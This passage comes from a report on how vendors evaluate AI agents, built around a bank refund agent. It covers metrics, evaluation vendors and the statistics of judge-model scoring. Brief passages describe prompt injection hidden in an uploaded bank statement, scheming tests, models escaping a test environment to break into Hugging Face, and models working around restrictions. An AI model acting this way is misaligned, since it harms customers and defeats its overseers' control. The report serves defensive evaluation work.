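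Microsoft uses "relevance" more broadly. Its relevance evaluator has a judge model rate the answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and directness. In Microsoft's example, the judge receives only the question and the answer, so it has to assess accuracy from its own knowledge, as in Splunk's correctness measure. A Microsoft architecture guide nevertheless lists this rating, Ragas' similarity score and a method from the MLflow toolkit as alternative ways to calculate the same property.

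### Task completion

For agents, the obvious test is whether they finished the job, but vendors disagree widely about how to judge this. The *Metrics Reference Glossary* from Cloudera, a data software company, defines task completion as a success-or-fail check on the final task's status code, a number that software returns to show whether it ran without an error. By this definition, the refund agent completes its task even if it pays the wrong customer, as long as it runs without an error.

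DeepEval has a language model extract the task and the outcome from the trace, then scores how well they match. Comet's *Agent Task Completion Judge* does something similar but often works from a written summary of the run, which is risky if the agent wrote it. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* sets a pass-or-fail test, which the agent passes only if its result is usable and meets all of the user's requirements. Strands Agents' *Partial Completion Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building agents, measures the fraction of the goal that the agent achieved, so a run might score 0.5 if a customer wanted a refund and a change of address but got only the change of address.

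These definitions can give the wrong result for the customer from earlier sections who wants a second refund in the same year. The agent should decline, but a judge that compares her request with the outcome could easily mark that as a failure, because she asked for £35 and didn't get it, and mark an agent that paid her as a success. DeepEval lets the tester supply the task instead of having a model extract it, and setting it to "apply the refund policy to this request" would fix the problem. Microsoft has a separate evaluator, task adherence, that checks whether the agent followed its instructions. In a walkthrough with a refund agent, Microsoft recommends starting with task adherence, along with checks on whether the agent understood the customer and called the right tools.

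### Tool-call correctness

To score tool calls, a tester usually lists the calls a good agent would make. For the second refund, those are looking up the account and checking the refund history. The agent should then decline in words.

DeepEval starts by dividing the number of tools the agent used correctly by the number it called. The OECD's public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes a similar metric that divides by the number of calls the tester expected. *Tool Correctness*, from the testing vendor Galtea, requires exactly the expected set of tools and penalises both missing and extra ones. Microsoft offers three modes for comparing the agent's steps with the expected ones. One requires an exact match. The other two allow extra steps, but one requires the expected steps in order and the other accepts them in any order.

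The table applies these rules to two bad agents. One looks up the account, skips the refund history and guesses. The other makes both expected calls and then issues the refund anyway.

| Rule | Agent skips the history check | Agent checks, then pays anyway |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEval: correct ÷ calls made | 1/1 = 1.0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| OECD catalogue: correct ÷ expected calls | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
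| Galtea: exact set | Penalised | Penalised |
| Microsoft: exact match | Fail | Fail |
| Microsoft: in order, extra steps allowed | Fail | Pass |

DeepEval's fraction is precision, so an agent that skips an expected call can still get a perfect score. The catalogue's is recall, which ignores extra calls. Microsoft reports both, along with a pass or fail result. An extra call is the main risk for a bank's refund agent, so a rule that tolerates extra steps is a poor choice unless another check looks at whether money moved. Extra steps are mostly harmless for an agent that searches the web, and requiring an exact match would fail it for being thorough.

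An agent can choose the correct tool but give it the wrong inputs. Microsoft's tool input accuracy evaluator checks that inputs have the right type and format, that none is missing or unexpected, and that their values are appropriate and come from the conversation. A refund of £350 instead of £35 would pass the type and format checks but fail the value check. Its tool call success evaluator checks only for technical errors. Microsoft warns that several of these evaluators, as well as its groundedness evaluator, have limited support for agents that use certain tools, including its own Azure AI Search. If the bank built its policy search on Azure AI Search, it would need to check these scores by hand or use another method.

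### Consistency

"Consistency" can refer to at least three properties. Ragas describes faithfulness as factual consistency with the documents. Microsoft's current list of built-in evaluators uses "logical consistency" in its definition of coherence, which concerns whether the parts of an answer fit together. Buyers of agents usually mean that the agent will do the same thing tomorrow that it did today.

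Measuring that third property requires repeated runs. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*ᵏ. An agent with an 80% success rate therefore has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵). To have an 80% chance of five straight successes, it would need a success rate of about 95.6% on each run. The same 80% agent has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. A vendor can describe this agent with a figure of 80%, 33% or 99.97%, and a reader who doesn't know what the figure measures learns very little from it.

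The 33% figure also depends on every task being equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half still averages 80%, but its rate of five successes in a row is the average of 100% and 7.8%, or about 54%. If it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the rate is 80%. A tester can avoid the assumption of equal difficulty by running each task five times and counting the tasks on which all five runs passed.

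These cases need different fixes. An agent that always fails on the same fifth of tasks probably has a gap in its instructions or tools that engineers can find. Random failures across all tasks are harder to fix, and the bank may have to add a confirmation step before any payment. An agent that pays the same half of refunds on every run is perfectly consistent, so the consistency figure is useful only alongside a measure of success.

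### Resistance to hostile input

Hostile input comes in two main forms. An attacker can type it, for example by claiming to be from the bank's IT department, or hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as an order to approve the refund placed in an uploaded bank statement. Microsoft has an evaluator for the second form, which checks whether the response followed an instruction in the retrieved material. Two other Microsoft evaluators test how prone an agent is to take explicitly forbidden actions and to expose sensitive data.

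Resistance to attack is usually summarised as the attack success rate, the share of hostile inputs that produce the forbidden behaviour. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts, 51% over 14 and 92% over 50.

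Suppose a vendor tests 100 forbidden behaviours with 50 attempts each, and 250 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The vendor can honestly report an attack success rate of 5%. If every attempt was equally likely to succeed, it can also honestly report that attackers produced about 92 of the 100 behaviours at least once. A developer would probably prefer to report the first figure, and a company that sells filters the second.

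A test in which no attack succeeds needs the same care. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3%. At 3%, an attacker with 50 attempts has roughly a 78% chance of getting through. To keep that chance to 5%, the bank would need a rate of about 0.1% per attempt, and showing that would take around 3,000 attempts with no successes.

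Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who sends the same failed message 50 times is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and one who studies each refusal and adapts is more likely to. The bank can also lower the odds by locking an account after a few suspicious messages. So the report should state whether the attackers were people or software, whether they could adapt, and how many attempts they had. It should also include the agent's success rate on ordinary requests, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

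### Toxicity and bias

Most toxicity measures are classifiers that assess one response at a time. Microsoft lists separate evaluators for hateful or unfair content, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and gives each a one-line definition but no formula. Testers typically report the share of responses that the classifier flags. The bank's agent will probably do well, since few models now respond abusively to questions about fees.

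Microsoft uses the same evaluator for bias and hate, so it detects text that a reader could recognise as discriminatory. The bank's larger risk is unequal treatment. An agent might be polite to every customer but approve refunds more often for those with certain names, and no single conversation would look biased.

To find that, a tester sends the same request many times and changes only the name or another detail that shouldn't matter, then compares the approval rates of the two groups:

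gap = approvals in group A ÷ requests from group A − approvals in group B ÷ requests from group B

If the agent approves 90 of 100 eligible customers in one group and 80 of 100 in the other, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.8 points. Even a gap this alarming is barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting a gap of three or four points, which would still harm many customers, would take thousands of requests.

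In April 2025, Microsoft announced a related measure called ungrounded attributes. It covers responses that infer something about a person, such as demographics or emotional state, without a basis in the material, and combines how often this happens with how severe it is. An agent that tells a customer "I can see you're struggling financially" after one overdraft could fail it.

### Compliance, trustworthiness and alignment

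Software that tests for regulatory compliance checks whether the agent followed a text that somebody supplied, which is not a legal finding. Microsoft recommends task adherence for "validating compliance in regulated environments". The evaluator compares the agent's actions with the rules in the agent's system message, the standing instructions that the bank's engineers wrote. Similarly, *Adherence*, from Trustwise, a vendor of controls for AI agents, gives a higher score when a response obeys the policy supplied to it.

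The check therefore covers only what the instructions say. If a regulation requires the bank to tell unhappy customers about the Ombudsman, and the engineers left that out of the instructions, an agent that never mentions the Ombudsman passes the check even though it breaks the rule. Many other legal duties, such as keeping records or having a person review certain decisions, can't be checked from conversations and require an audit of the bank. An adherence score is useful evidence that the agent does what the bank told it to do, but a lawyer still has to compare the instructions with the law.

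Trustworthiness usually refers to several properties. Gartner's *AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, a buyers' page from the market research firm, lists explainability, correctness, relevance and fairness as "trust measures". OECD's catalogue includes the fraction of supported claims as a metric for trustworthy AI and files it under explainability and transparency. Scale's *Public Sector Test & Evaluation for Computer Vision and Large Language Models*, a product page, offers government buyers confidence that their AI is "trustworthy, safe, and meets benchmarks". Scale uses expert raters, automated benchmarks and simulated hostile prompts, none of which produces a trustworthiness score.

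Bundles are risky when a vendor averages their scores into one number. An agent with 1.0 for groundedness, 0.9 for relevance, 1.0 for toxicity and 0.2 for resistance to attack averages about 0.78, which looks respectable even though most attackers can take over the agent. The bank would do better to set a separate minimum for each property.

"Alignment" has drifted furthest from its original use. In AI safety research, it usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. In DeepEval's task completion formula, the "alignment score" measures how well the outcome matches the task. In Gartner's description of the market, platforms ensure alignment by stopping regressions and unexpected outputs before they reach customers. A regression is a case that the previous version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, so an agent that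 pays second refunds has not regressed if the previous version paid them too.

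## Seven kinds of evaluation vendor

Once the bank has decided which properties to test, it needs someone to supply the tests. Some vendors would rent it software and leave its staff to write the tasks. Others would bring their own tasks and return a score or a report. Gartner published a guide to "AI evaluation and observability platforms" in February 2026, according to Openlayer (2026), one of the vendors in it. Observability means keeping records detailed enough for engineers to work out why a system behaved as it did. The guide covers tools that organisations use on their own AI systems, which are only part of the market.

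Sorting vendors by what the customer gets for its money gives seven kinds:

1. Development and monitoring platforms (Braintrust, Arize, LangSmith) rent out software for writing and running tests.
2. Sellers of trained scorers (Galileo, Patronus AI) supply models that they have trained to grade answers.
3. Security testers (Promptfoo) supply attacks and the software to run them.
4. Makers of test sets and rankings (Vals AI, Artificial Analysis, Arena) compare many models.
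5. Data suppliers (Scale AI) sell training data to developers and also test their models.
6. Specialists in dangerous capabilities (Irregular, Apollo Research) examine the most capable models for the companies that build them.
7. Consultancies and cloud platforms (Accenture's Faculty, Amazon, Google, Microsoft) include evaluation in a larger sale.

Some vendors fit more than one kind, and a few changed kind during 2026.

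### Development and monitoring platforms

On a platform like Braintrust, the bank's engineers would do most of the work themselves. They would load the refund tasks and choose or write a scorer, which returns a number between 0 and 1. The scorer can be code, instructions to a judge model, or one of Braintrust's ready-made scorers for common checks such as factuality.

The same platform offers classifiers, which attach a label to a conversation without ranking it. The bank could label every live conversation as a refund request, a complaint or something else, then check only the complaints to see whether the agent mentioned the Ombudsman.

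LangSmith, a similar product from the software company LangChain, separates offline evaluation, which uses prepared tasks before launch, from online evaluation, which scores live conversations. One of its offline methods is backtesting, in which engineers replay past conversations through a new version of the agent. If the bank wants to change models, it can see how the new one would have answered last month's customers. The questions are realistic because they come from real customers, and nobody has to write them. The method works best on a customer's first message. If the old agent asked for the date of the fee and the new one asks for the amount, the customer's recorded reply ("12 March") no longer makes sense.

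LangSmith also lets customers combine several scores into one, using weights they choose. LangChain's example is 70% accuracy, 20% clarity and 10% conciseness. With those weights, an agent that scores 0.6 for accuracy and 1.0 for the other two gets 0.72 and beats an agent that scores 0.7 on all three. The software calculates any formula the customer enters, so the bank has to decide whether it wants the clearer agent or the more accurate one.

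Arize sells a platform called AX and maintains an open-source one called Phoenix. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) reports that developers use AX to evaluate applications and agents before and after launch. Dynatrace, the monitoring company that now owns Arize, says both products will continue while it gradually builds Arize's features into its own.

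All these vendors leave the customer to find out whether a judge model is reliable. LangChain's *Continuously improve agent quality* tells buyers that judge models "don't always get it right" and recommends sending samples to human reviewers who flag disagreements. Langfuse gives the same advice for its own platform because the customer wrote the judge's instructions. That's fair, since no vendor can publish an error rate for instructions a customer has just written. But vendors could publish error rates for their ready-made scorers. LangChain has offered ready-made scorers for hallucination, correctness and conciseness, and Braintrust calls its own "battle-tested", but neither company gives an error rate next to those descriptions.

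Customers pay for how much they use. Braintrust has a free plan with 10,000 scores a month, and a $249 plan with 50,000 and a charge of $1.50 for each further thousand. If the bank runs its 200 tasks five times each and applies four scorers, it produces 4,000 scores, so the free plan covers two full tests a month. Scoring 100,000 live conversations with the same four scorers would cost about $774 on the $249 plan, before charges for data and for the judge model. This is cheap for a bank, whose staff would spend 100 hours on the 200 tasks if each took half an hour to write and check.

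The plans also limit how long the vendors keep data. According to LangChain's *Pricing*, LangSmith keeps an ordinary trace for 14 days, or for 180 days at extra cost. Braintrust's free plan also keeps data for 14 days. If a customer disputes a refund after three months, the bank may no longer have the record unless it paid for longer storage or kept a copy. Both vendors let large customers run the software on their own computers, which would keep account data inside the bank.

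### Trained scorers

A bank that doesn't want to write instructions for a judge can buy ready-made scorers from a vendor. A small model trained to grade answers costs less to run than a large general-purpose one, so the bank could afford to check more of its live conversations. Galileo trained such models, called Luna. Patronus AI released one called Lynx, which detects answers that the supplied documents don't support.

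Neither company is now a simple example of this kind of vendor. Galileo offered more than 20 ready-made metrics when Cisco agreed to buy it in 2026, according to Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo*. Splunk now sells the product, and some of its metrics, such as the correctness metric in the previous section, use a general model instead of a trained scorer. A buyer therefore needs to check which model each metric uses.

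Patronus AI has kept its name but changed its product. In June 2026, it announced $50 million in new funding and a line of "Digital World Models", which generate simulated software environments where agents can practise and take tests (Patronus AI, 2026). It says most of the leading AI developers and large cloud companies are customers. According to Inc. Russia, the company began with software development and financial operations, where a program can check the result objectively, and uses no human graders. For the refund agent, such an environment could check thousands of times whether money left the account, but it would be much less useful for checking whether the agent explained a refusal kindly. Its chief executive, Anand Kannappan, says tasks without an objective check are the next priority.

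Scorers have become a feature of the development platforms. LangChain sells "Tuned Evaluators", judges that it manages for its customers. They are in public beta and available only on some paid plans in the United States. LangChain charges 1.5 cents per run for one of them, Perceived Error. Running it once on each of 100,000 conversations would cost $1,500. That is about twice what Braintrust would charge the bank to record four scores on each, but Braintrust's price leaves out the cost of the judging model. A 1% sample would cost $15 but would miss most rare faults.

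A customer using a trained scorer usually sees the score and the conversation but not the examples the scorer was trained on. If those examples came from general question-answering, the scorer may have learned nothing that helps it decide whether "one refund a year" means a calendar year or twelve months. The bank can check by running the scorer on conversations its staff have already marked and comparing the results.

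### Security testers

Promptfoo began as open-source software for testing prompts and grew into a paid platform for security teams. Techzine reports that Promptfoo tests for prompt injection (hostile instructions inserted into the model's input), jailbreaks (messages designed to bypass a model's restrictions), data leaks and unsafe use of tools. The customer writes the prompts, expected results and pass rules in configuration files, and the software runs these tests on one or more models or applications.

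The bank could turn the bank statement with hidden instructions from the previous section into such a test, which the agent passes if it never calls the refund tool. Engineers can run all the tests automatically each time they change the agent, so if an old weakness returns, they will see it before launch. The customer can read the open-source code and see the attacks, the replies and the rules that decided each result.

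Passing shows only that a system resisted the attacks in the collection. A fraudster who invents a new trick, or spends three days building a plausible story, may still get through.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents in companies. RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to keep supporting the open-source tools. It is less certain whether Promptfoo's paid platform will remain a separate product.

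### Test sets and rankings

Makers of test sets write a set of tasks and run it on many models so that buyers can compare them. Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds benchmarks of industry-specific work. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Artificial Analysis runs a range of benchmarks on new models and combines the results into an index, which it publishes alongside the models' prices and speeds. Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own question, asks which is better, and ranks the models from the votes.

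Visitors to Arena supply the tasks and the verdicts, while the other two companies choose the tasks and run the scoring. Readers get the rankings for free, and the companies get money from investors, data subscriptions and private work for developers and businesses. Readers can usually see how a company calculates its scores but not all of the tasks, because developers could train on them if they were published.

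The bank couldn't use any of these rankings to find out whether an agent follows its refund policy. A benchmark of financial work probably tests analysis of company accounts, which has little to do with explaining a £35 fee. Arena's voters don't know the bank's rules, so they may well prefer the agent that apologises warmly and promises a second refund.

### Data suppliers

Scale AI offers Scale Evaluation to companies that develop the most capable models. Scale writes the task sets and keeps them private. It combines human ratings of the answers with automated benchmarks. Its red team, which Scale says has thousands of people, searches for harmful behaviour in areas such as privacy, cyberattacks and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. The developer receives a breakdown of its model's results by subject and version. Scale sells a similar service to governments.

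Scale, which is best known for selling training data, says that custom task sets aimed at a model's weaknesses allow "precise improvements via new training data". A developer may find it convenient to get both from one vendor, since the people who found the weakness understand what examples would help. But the next score becomes harder to interpret, because if the new examples closely resemble the test tasks, the model can improve on the test without improving much on anything else. Testing the model again therefore requires fresh tasks, ideally from people who haven't seen the training data.

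Patronus AI raises the same problem now that it sells environments for both training and testing. An agent trained and tested on the same simulated refund system, for example, may have learned the quirks of the simulation.

On its product pages, Scale describes its raters as experts and promises "transparent metrics" about their quality, but it gives no figures there for how often two raters agree. Those figures are worth asking for, because if two experts often disagree about whether a reply counts as financial advice, a small difference between two models on that subject means little.

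### Specialists in dangerous capabilities

Irregular and Apollo Research sell expert time, or sometimes give it away. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. The evaluator usually designs the tasks, builds the test environment and interprets the traces, because the developer wants expertise it lacks or an outside opinion of its own tests.

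The customer is normally the developer, which supplies the unreleased model. Its agreement with the evaluator determines how much it can inspect. The public often sees only a summary in the document that accompanies a new model, and can rarely check the scorer or tell how many attempts the evaluator made.

METR does similar work with money from donors. In August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reports, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The same month, two METR employees and a contractor helped write a report on OpenAI's models escaping a test environment and breaking into the software platform Hugging Face. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for that work. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it can examine only a few models closely.

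### Consultancies and cloud platforms

Anthropic has hired Accenture's Faculty to evaluate Claude from inside Anthropic. Faculty belongs in this group, not with the specialists, because its parent also earns money by installing AI in other companies. According to CNBC, Anthropic has said there are "as yet, no standards" for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, so readers can't yet know what evidence Faculty will publish.

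Cloud platforms sell evaluation as one feature among many. A bank that rents computing power and models from Microsoft can also use the evaluators described in the previous section, and Amazon and Google offer evaluation tools to their cloud customers. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, includes scorers and judge models that work during development and on live conversations. Customers supply the tasks and can choose between the platform's scorers and their own.

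These tools are convenient, since the bank's data and agent may already be on the platform and nobody has to negotiate another contract. But the platform earns more from a launched agent than from a test that delays the launch. This conflict of interest matters less when the bank writes its own tasks and reads the failures, because the platform then has little influence over the score, and more when the bank accepts the default metrics and pass marks without checking them.

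### The seven kinds compared

| Kind and examples | What it sells | Who writes the tasks | Who or what scores | What the customer can inspect | Who pays | Published validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and monitoring platforms: Braintrust, Arize, LangSmith | Software for tests and live monitoring | Customer | Customer's code, judge models and reviewers | Its own tasks, scorers and traces | Mainly deployers, by usage | Little; customers check their own scorers |
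| Trained scorers: Galileo (now part of Splunk), Patronus AI (now mainly simulated environments) | Ready-made metrics; environments for agents | Customer; Patronus for its environments | Vendor's models, general models or programs | Scores and conversations, rarely a scorer's training examples | Deployers; at Patronus, many developers | Vendors' own figures for some scorers |
| Security testers: Promptfoo | Free and paid attack software | Customer, with help from the software | Rules or judge models that the customer sets | Attacks, replies, rules and open-source code | Security and engineering teams | Mainly the public code |
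| Test sets and rankings: Vals AI, Artificial Analysis, Arena | Comparisons of models, private tests, data | Vendor; at Arena, visitors | Programs, people and judge models; at Arena, votes | Scores and method, often only some tasks | Investors, developers and business customers | Descriptions of method |
| Data suppliers: Scale AI | Private task sets, expert ratings, red-teaming, training data | Vendor | Human raters and automated benchmarks | Detailed results | Developers and governments | Claims of quality control, without figures on its product pages |
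| Specialists: Irregular, Apollo Research | Expert tests and reports | Evaluator | Evaluator's programs and staff | Whatever the contract allows; the public often gets a summary | Developers, sometimes donors | Varies from report to report |
| Consultancies and cloud platforms: Faculty, Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Evaluation within consulting or cloud services | Consultants; on cloud platforms, the customer | Consultants; built-in or custom scorers | Cloud customers see their own tests; consulting clients see what they agree | Developers for Faculty; deployers for cloud tools | Definitions for many cloud metrics; no common reporting standard for consultants inside developers |

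Vendors do worst in the table's "published validation" column. Most explain what a score is supposed to mean, but far fewer show how often it is wrong.

### Which of them can the bank use?

The bank starts with perhaps a dozen candidate models. Rankings are useful at this stage, because testing them all properly would take weeks and most are probably too slow, too expensive or too weak. The bank shouldn't use rankings to choose between the last two, because its own instructions and policy search could easily reverse a small difference measured on somebody else's tasks.

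For those last two, the bank needs a development platform. The question is now whether its agent applies its refund policy correctly to its customers, and only the bank's staff can write down the right answers. The platform will run the tasks and show which results changed between versions. It won't detect that the task writers forgot customers whom the bank charged twice, and the bank must still decide whether paying 2% of refunds wrongly is acceptable.

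Before launch, the bank would use a security tester to see whether a stranger can persuade the agent to make a payment or reveal a balance. It should also pay somebody to attack the agent by hand, since the money at stake will attract people who are more persistent than an automated test. Good security results don't make up for poor handling of ordinary requests, so the bank has to run both sets of tests on the same version.

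After launch, a trained scorer can check far more conversations than the bank's staff could and flag replies that the policy documents don't support. It will miss errors in the documents themselves, such as an outdated fee.

It also isn't obvious who at the bank should act on the warnings. In TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, the analyst Torsten Volk says that IT operations staff are mostly responsible for such monitoring but don't know where to begin. They can see that the refund tool has stopped responding, but they may not know that the agent has started applying the twelve-month rule to the wrong people. A member of the complaints team would spot that at once.

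Expert raters would help with replies that need judgement. For example, "You could move your overdraft to a loan" may count as financial advice, and a short program or a cheap scorer probably can't settle whether it does. Scale lists unqualified advice among the risks it looks for, but it designed its service around developers and governments. A bank with one support agent would probably do better to ask its own compliance staff to mark a few hundred conversations.

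The specialists' reports are worth reading even though the bank will probably never hire them. If an evaluator finds that a model tends to work around restrictions when it can't finish a task, the bank has a reason to put a hard limit on the refund tool. But the report won't show how often the model does this in conversations about overdraft fees, and a model with no dangerous abilities can still get the fees wrong.

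A consultancy could do all of this for the bank, and a bank without experienced engineers may need one. The bank should then ask for the tasks, scorers and traces as well as the slides. If the same firm built the agent, the bank should have someone else write at least some of the tasks, because a team that misread the refund policy when building the agent will probably misread it again when writing the test.

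Whichever vendor it picks, the bank should keep its own copy of the refund tasks, the expected outcomes and its reviewers' verdicts. Arize, Galileo and Promptfoo all agreed to be acquired in 2026, and a new owner may merge a product into something the bank doesn't use. Steve Koelpin, an engineer at a Fortune 50 company, told TechTarget that the question about Cisco's purchase was whether Galileo would become part of Splunk's normal workflow or "another pane of glass nobody wants to manage". The bank can replace a dashboard in a few weeks, but rewriting the tasks would take another 100 hours.

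## Scoring by language model and how it is checked

When a vendor's dashboard shows an 80% pass rate for the bank's agent, a scorer (a program, a person or a judge model) has decided each pass and probably got some wrong.

In the refund test, a program can check the payment, but a person or a judge model has to read the agent's explanation. A member of the complaints team might need two minutes per conversation, so marking 100,000 live conversations would take more than 3,300 hours. A judge model could read them all in a day, but it will make mistakes, and the bank can measure those mistakes only if people mark some of the same conversations.

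### How a judge model marks an answer

To get a verdict from a judge model, software assembles a prompt from the customer's question, the policy documents, the agent's reply and a rubric that sets out what earns each mark. Under the rubric for the second refund, a reply might pass if it declines and mentions the earlier refund, and fail if it promises money. The model normally writes some reasoning followed by a mark, which software then extracts. If the mark is a number, a threshold turns it into a pass or a fail.

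*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) gives a typical prompt. It asks the judge how confident it is, from 1 to 5, that the answer is "good and accurate", defines each number, and tells the judge to put the score on the last line.

Each step can go wrong. A rubric that requires a "good" answer leaves the judge to decide whether a correct but unwelcome refusal is good. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 fails more bad answers but also more good ones. The output step can fail almost completely. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-13B-Chat for pass-or-fail verdicts. Its accuracy was 3.3%, far worse than guessing, because it did not follow the requested format and their software couldn't read its verdicts.

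### Scorers trained for one job

The cheaper scorers that vendors train need no rubric from the customer, because they have learned the rule from labelled examples.

Patronus AI's Lynx, which checks whether documents support an answer, is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Ravi and colleagues trained it on 2,400 examples, each with a question, a document, an answer and a verdict, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the reasoning behind each verdict. Like a general judge, Lynx explains its reasoning before it passes or fails an answer. The larger version costs less to run than the biggest commercial models but is still expensive, since its makers tested it on eight high-end Nvidia chips.

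Galileo's Luna is far smaller, with 440 million parameters, and writes no text. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024), in *Luna*, describe how it works. Luna splits the documents into sections and compares the whole answer with each section in turn. For every token in the answer, it estimates the probability that the section supports it, and keeps the highest value from any section. The support for the whole answer is then the support for its weakest token:

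hallucination probability = 1 − support for the least supported token

The answer about overdraft refunds ended with a true but undocumented sentence on the Financial Ombudsman Service. If any token in that sentence never scores above 0.10, Luna gives the whole answer a hallucination probability of at least 0.90, however well the documents support the rest. Luna therefore behaves like an all-or-nothing groundedness rule, with the same penalty for long answers. Belyi and colleagues estimate that it costs 97% less than marking with GPT-3.5, which was a cheap general model in 2024 and is now several generations old.

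Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, makes a scorer called HHEM that returns a probability that the answer is consistent with the documents. In Sardana's example, the document is "I am in the United States", the answer is "I am in California", and HHEM gives 0.3. The document neither supports nor contradicts the answer, so the bank would have to decide whether 0.3 is a fail.

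### Measuring agreement with people

To check a scorer, the bank has staff mark a sample of conversations without seeing the scorer's marks, then compares the two sets of marks. Suppose staff mark 200 conversations and find that the agent handled 180 well and 20 badly.

| | Staff say good | Staff say bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 171 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 10 |

The judge agrees with the staff on 181 of the 200 outputs, or 90.5%. A judge that passed every output would agree with them on 180, or 90%. When most outputs are good, raw agreement mostly reflects the share of good outputs.

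Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge better than agreement does. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, here 171 of 180, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 10 of 20, or 0.50. The 90.5% agreement rate doesn't show that this judge misses half of the bad conversations.

Cohen's kappa is a single figure that adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

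Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept its own pass rate but marked at random. The staff pass 90% of conversations and the judge passes 90.5%, so they would both pass 81.45% and both fail 0.95%, a chance agreement of 82.4%. Kappa is (0.905 − 0.824) ÷ (1 − 0.824), or 0.46. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

A judge's kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs it scores. If the agent improved until 98% of its conversations were good, and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, raw agreement would rise to 94% while kappa would fall to about 0.23. Vendors that report kappa should therefore also report what share of the test outputs were good. With that share and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a buyer can calculate kappa, raw agreement and other measures of the judge's accuracy.

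Judges that score on a scale need another check. *BenGER (2026)*, a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics together because correlation can't reveal a judge that is always too strict. A judge that gives every reply exactly one point less than people do correlates perfectly with them, but with a pass mark of 3, it fails every reply that people gave a 3.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

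Suppose the bank has two agents left on its shortlist. Careful human marking of every task would show that System A passes 74% and System B 70%, but the bank uses a judge model instead. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both agents, while its specificity is 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B, perhaps because B writes warm, well-organised replies even when it breaks the refund policy.

The judge passes most good answers and also some bad ones, so the pass rate that the bank sees is:

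observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For A, that is 0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.15 = 0.705. For B, it is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.735. B appears to lead by three points, although it is really four points behind. Adding tasks won't correct this and will only make the bank more certain of the wrong figures.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of error pushes low scores up and high scores down. The two effects cancel when the true rate is (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity). That rate is 60% for A, so A's 74% comes out too low. It is about 78% for B, so B's 70% comes out too high.

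Rearranging the equation gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the algebra and calls it the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. The formula gives 0.555 ÷ 0.75 = 0.74 for A and 0.385 ÷ 0.55 = 0.70 for B.

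*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that measuring the judge once and using the result for every system works only if the judge makes the same errors on each. The bank's judge has a different specificity for each agent. Using 0.75 for both, halfway between the real values, leaves B ahead.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Rate the judge reports | 70.5% | 73.5% |
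| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.75 | 70.0% | 74.6% |

Applying the same correction to two agents can never change their order, because the agent with the higher observed rate will also have the higher corrected rate. The bank therefore needs human labels for outputs from each agent it compares. It also needs them for each new version of an agent, since a rewrite that makes the replies more polished may also make the bad ones harder to catch.

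### How many human labels the correction needs

The labels have to cover both good and bad outputs, because sensitivity is estimated from the outputs people marked good and specificity from those they marked bad. If the bank labels 200 random outputs from A, only about 52 will be bad, and a specificity of 0.85 estimated from 52 cases has a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for how this uncertainty affects the corrected score. Suppose the judge has marked so many tasks that its observed rates are practically exact, and the bank has 200 human labels for each agent. The margin on the corrected gap between A and B is about 10.8 points, much larger than the real gap of four.

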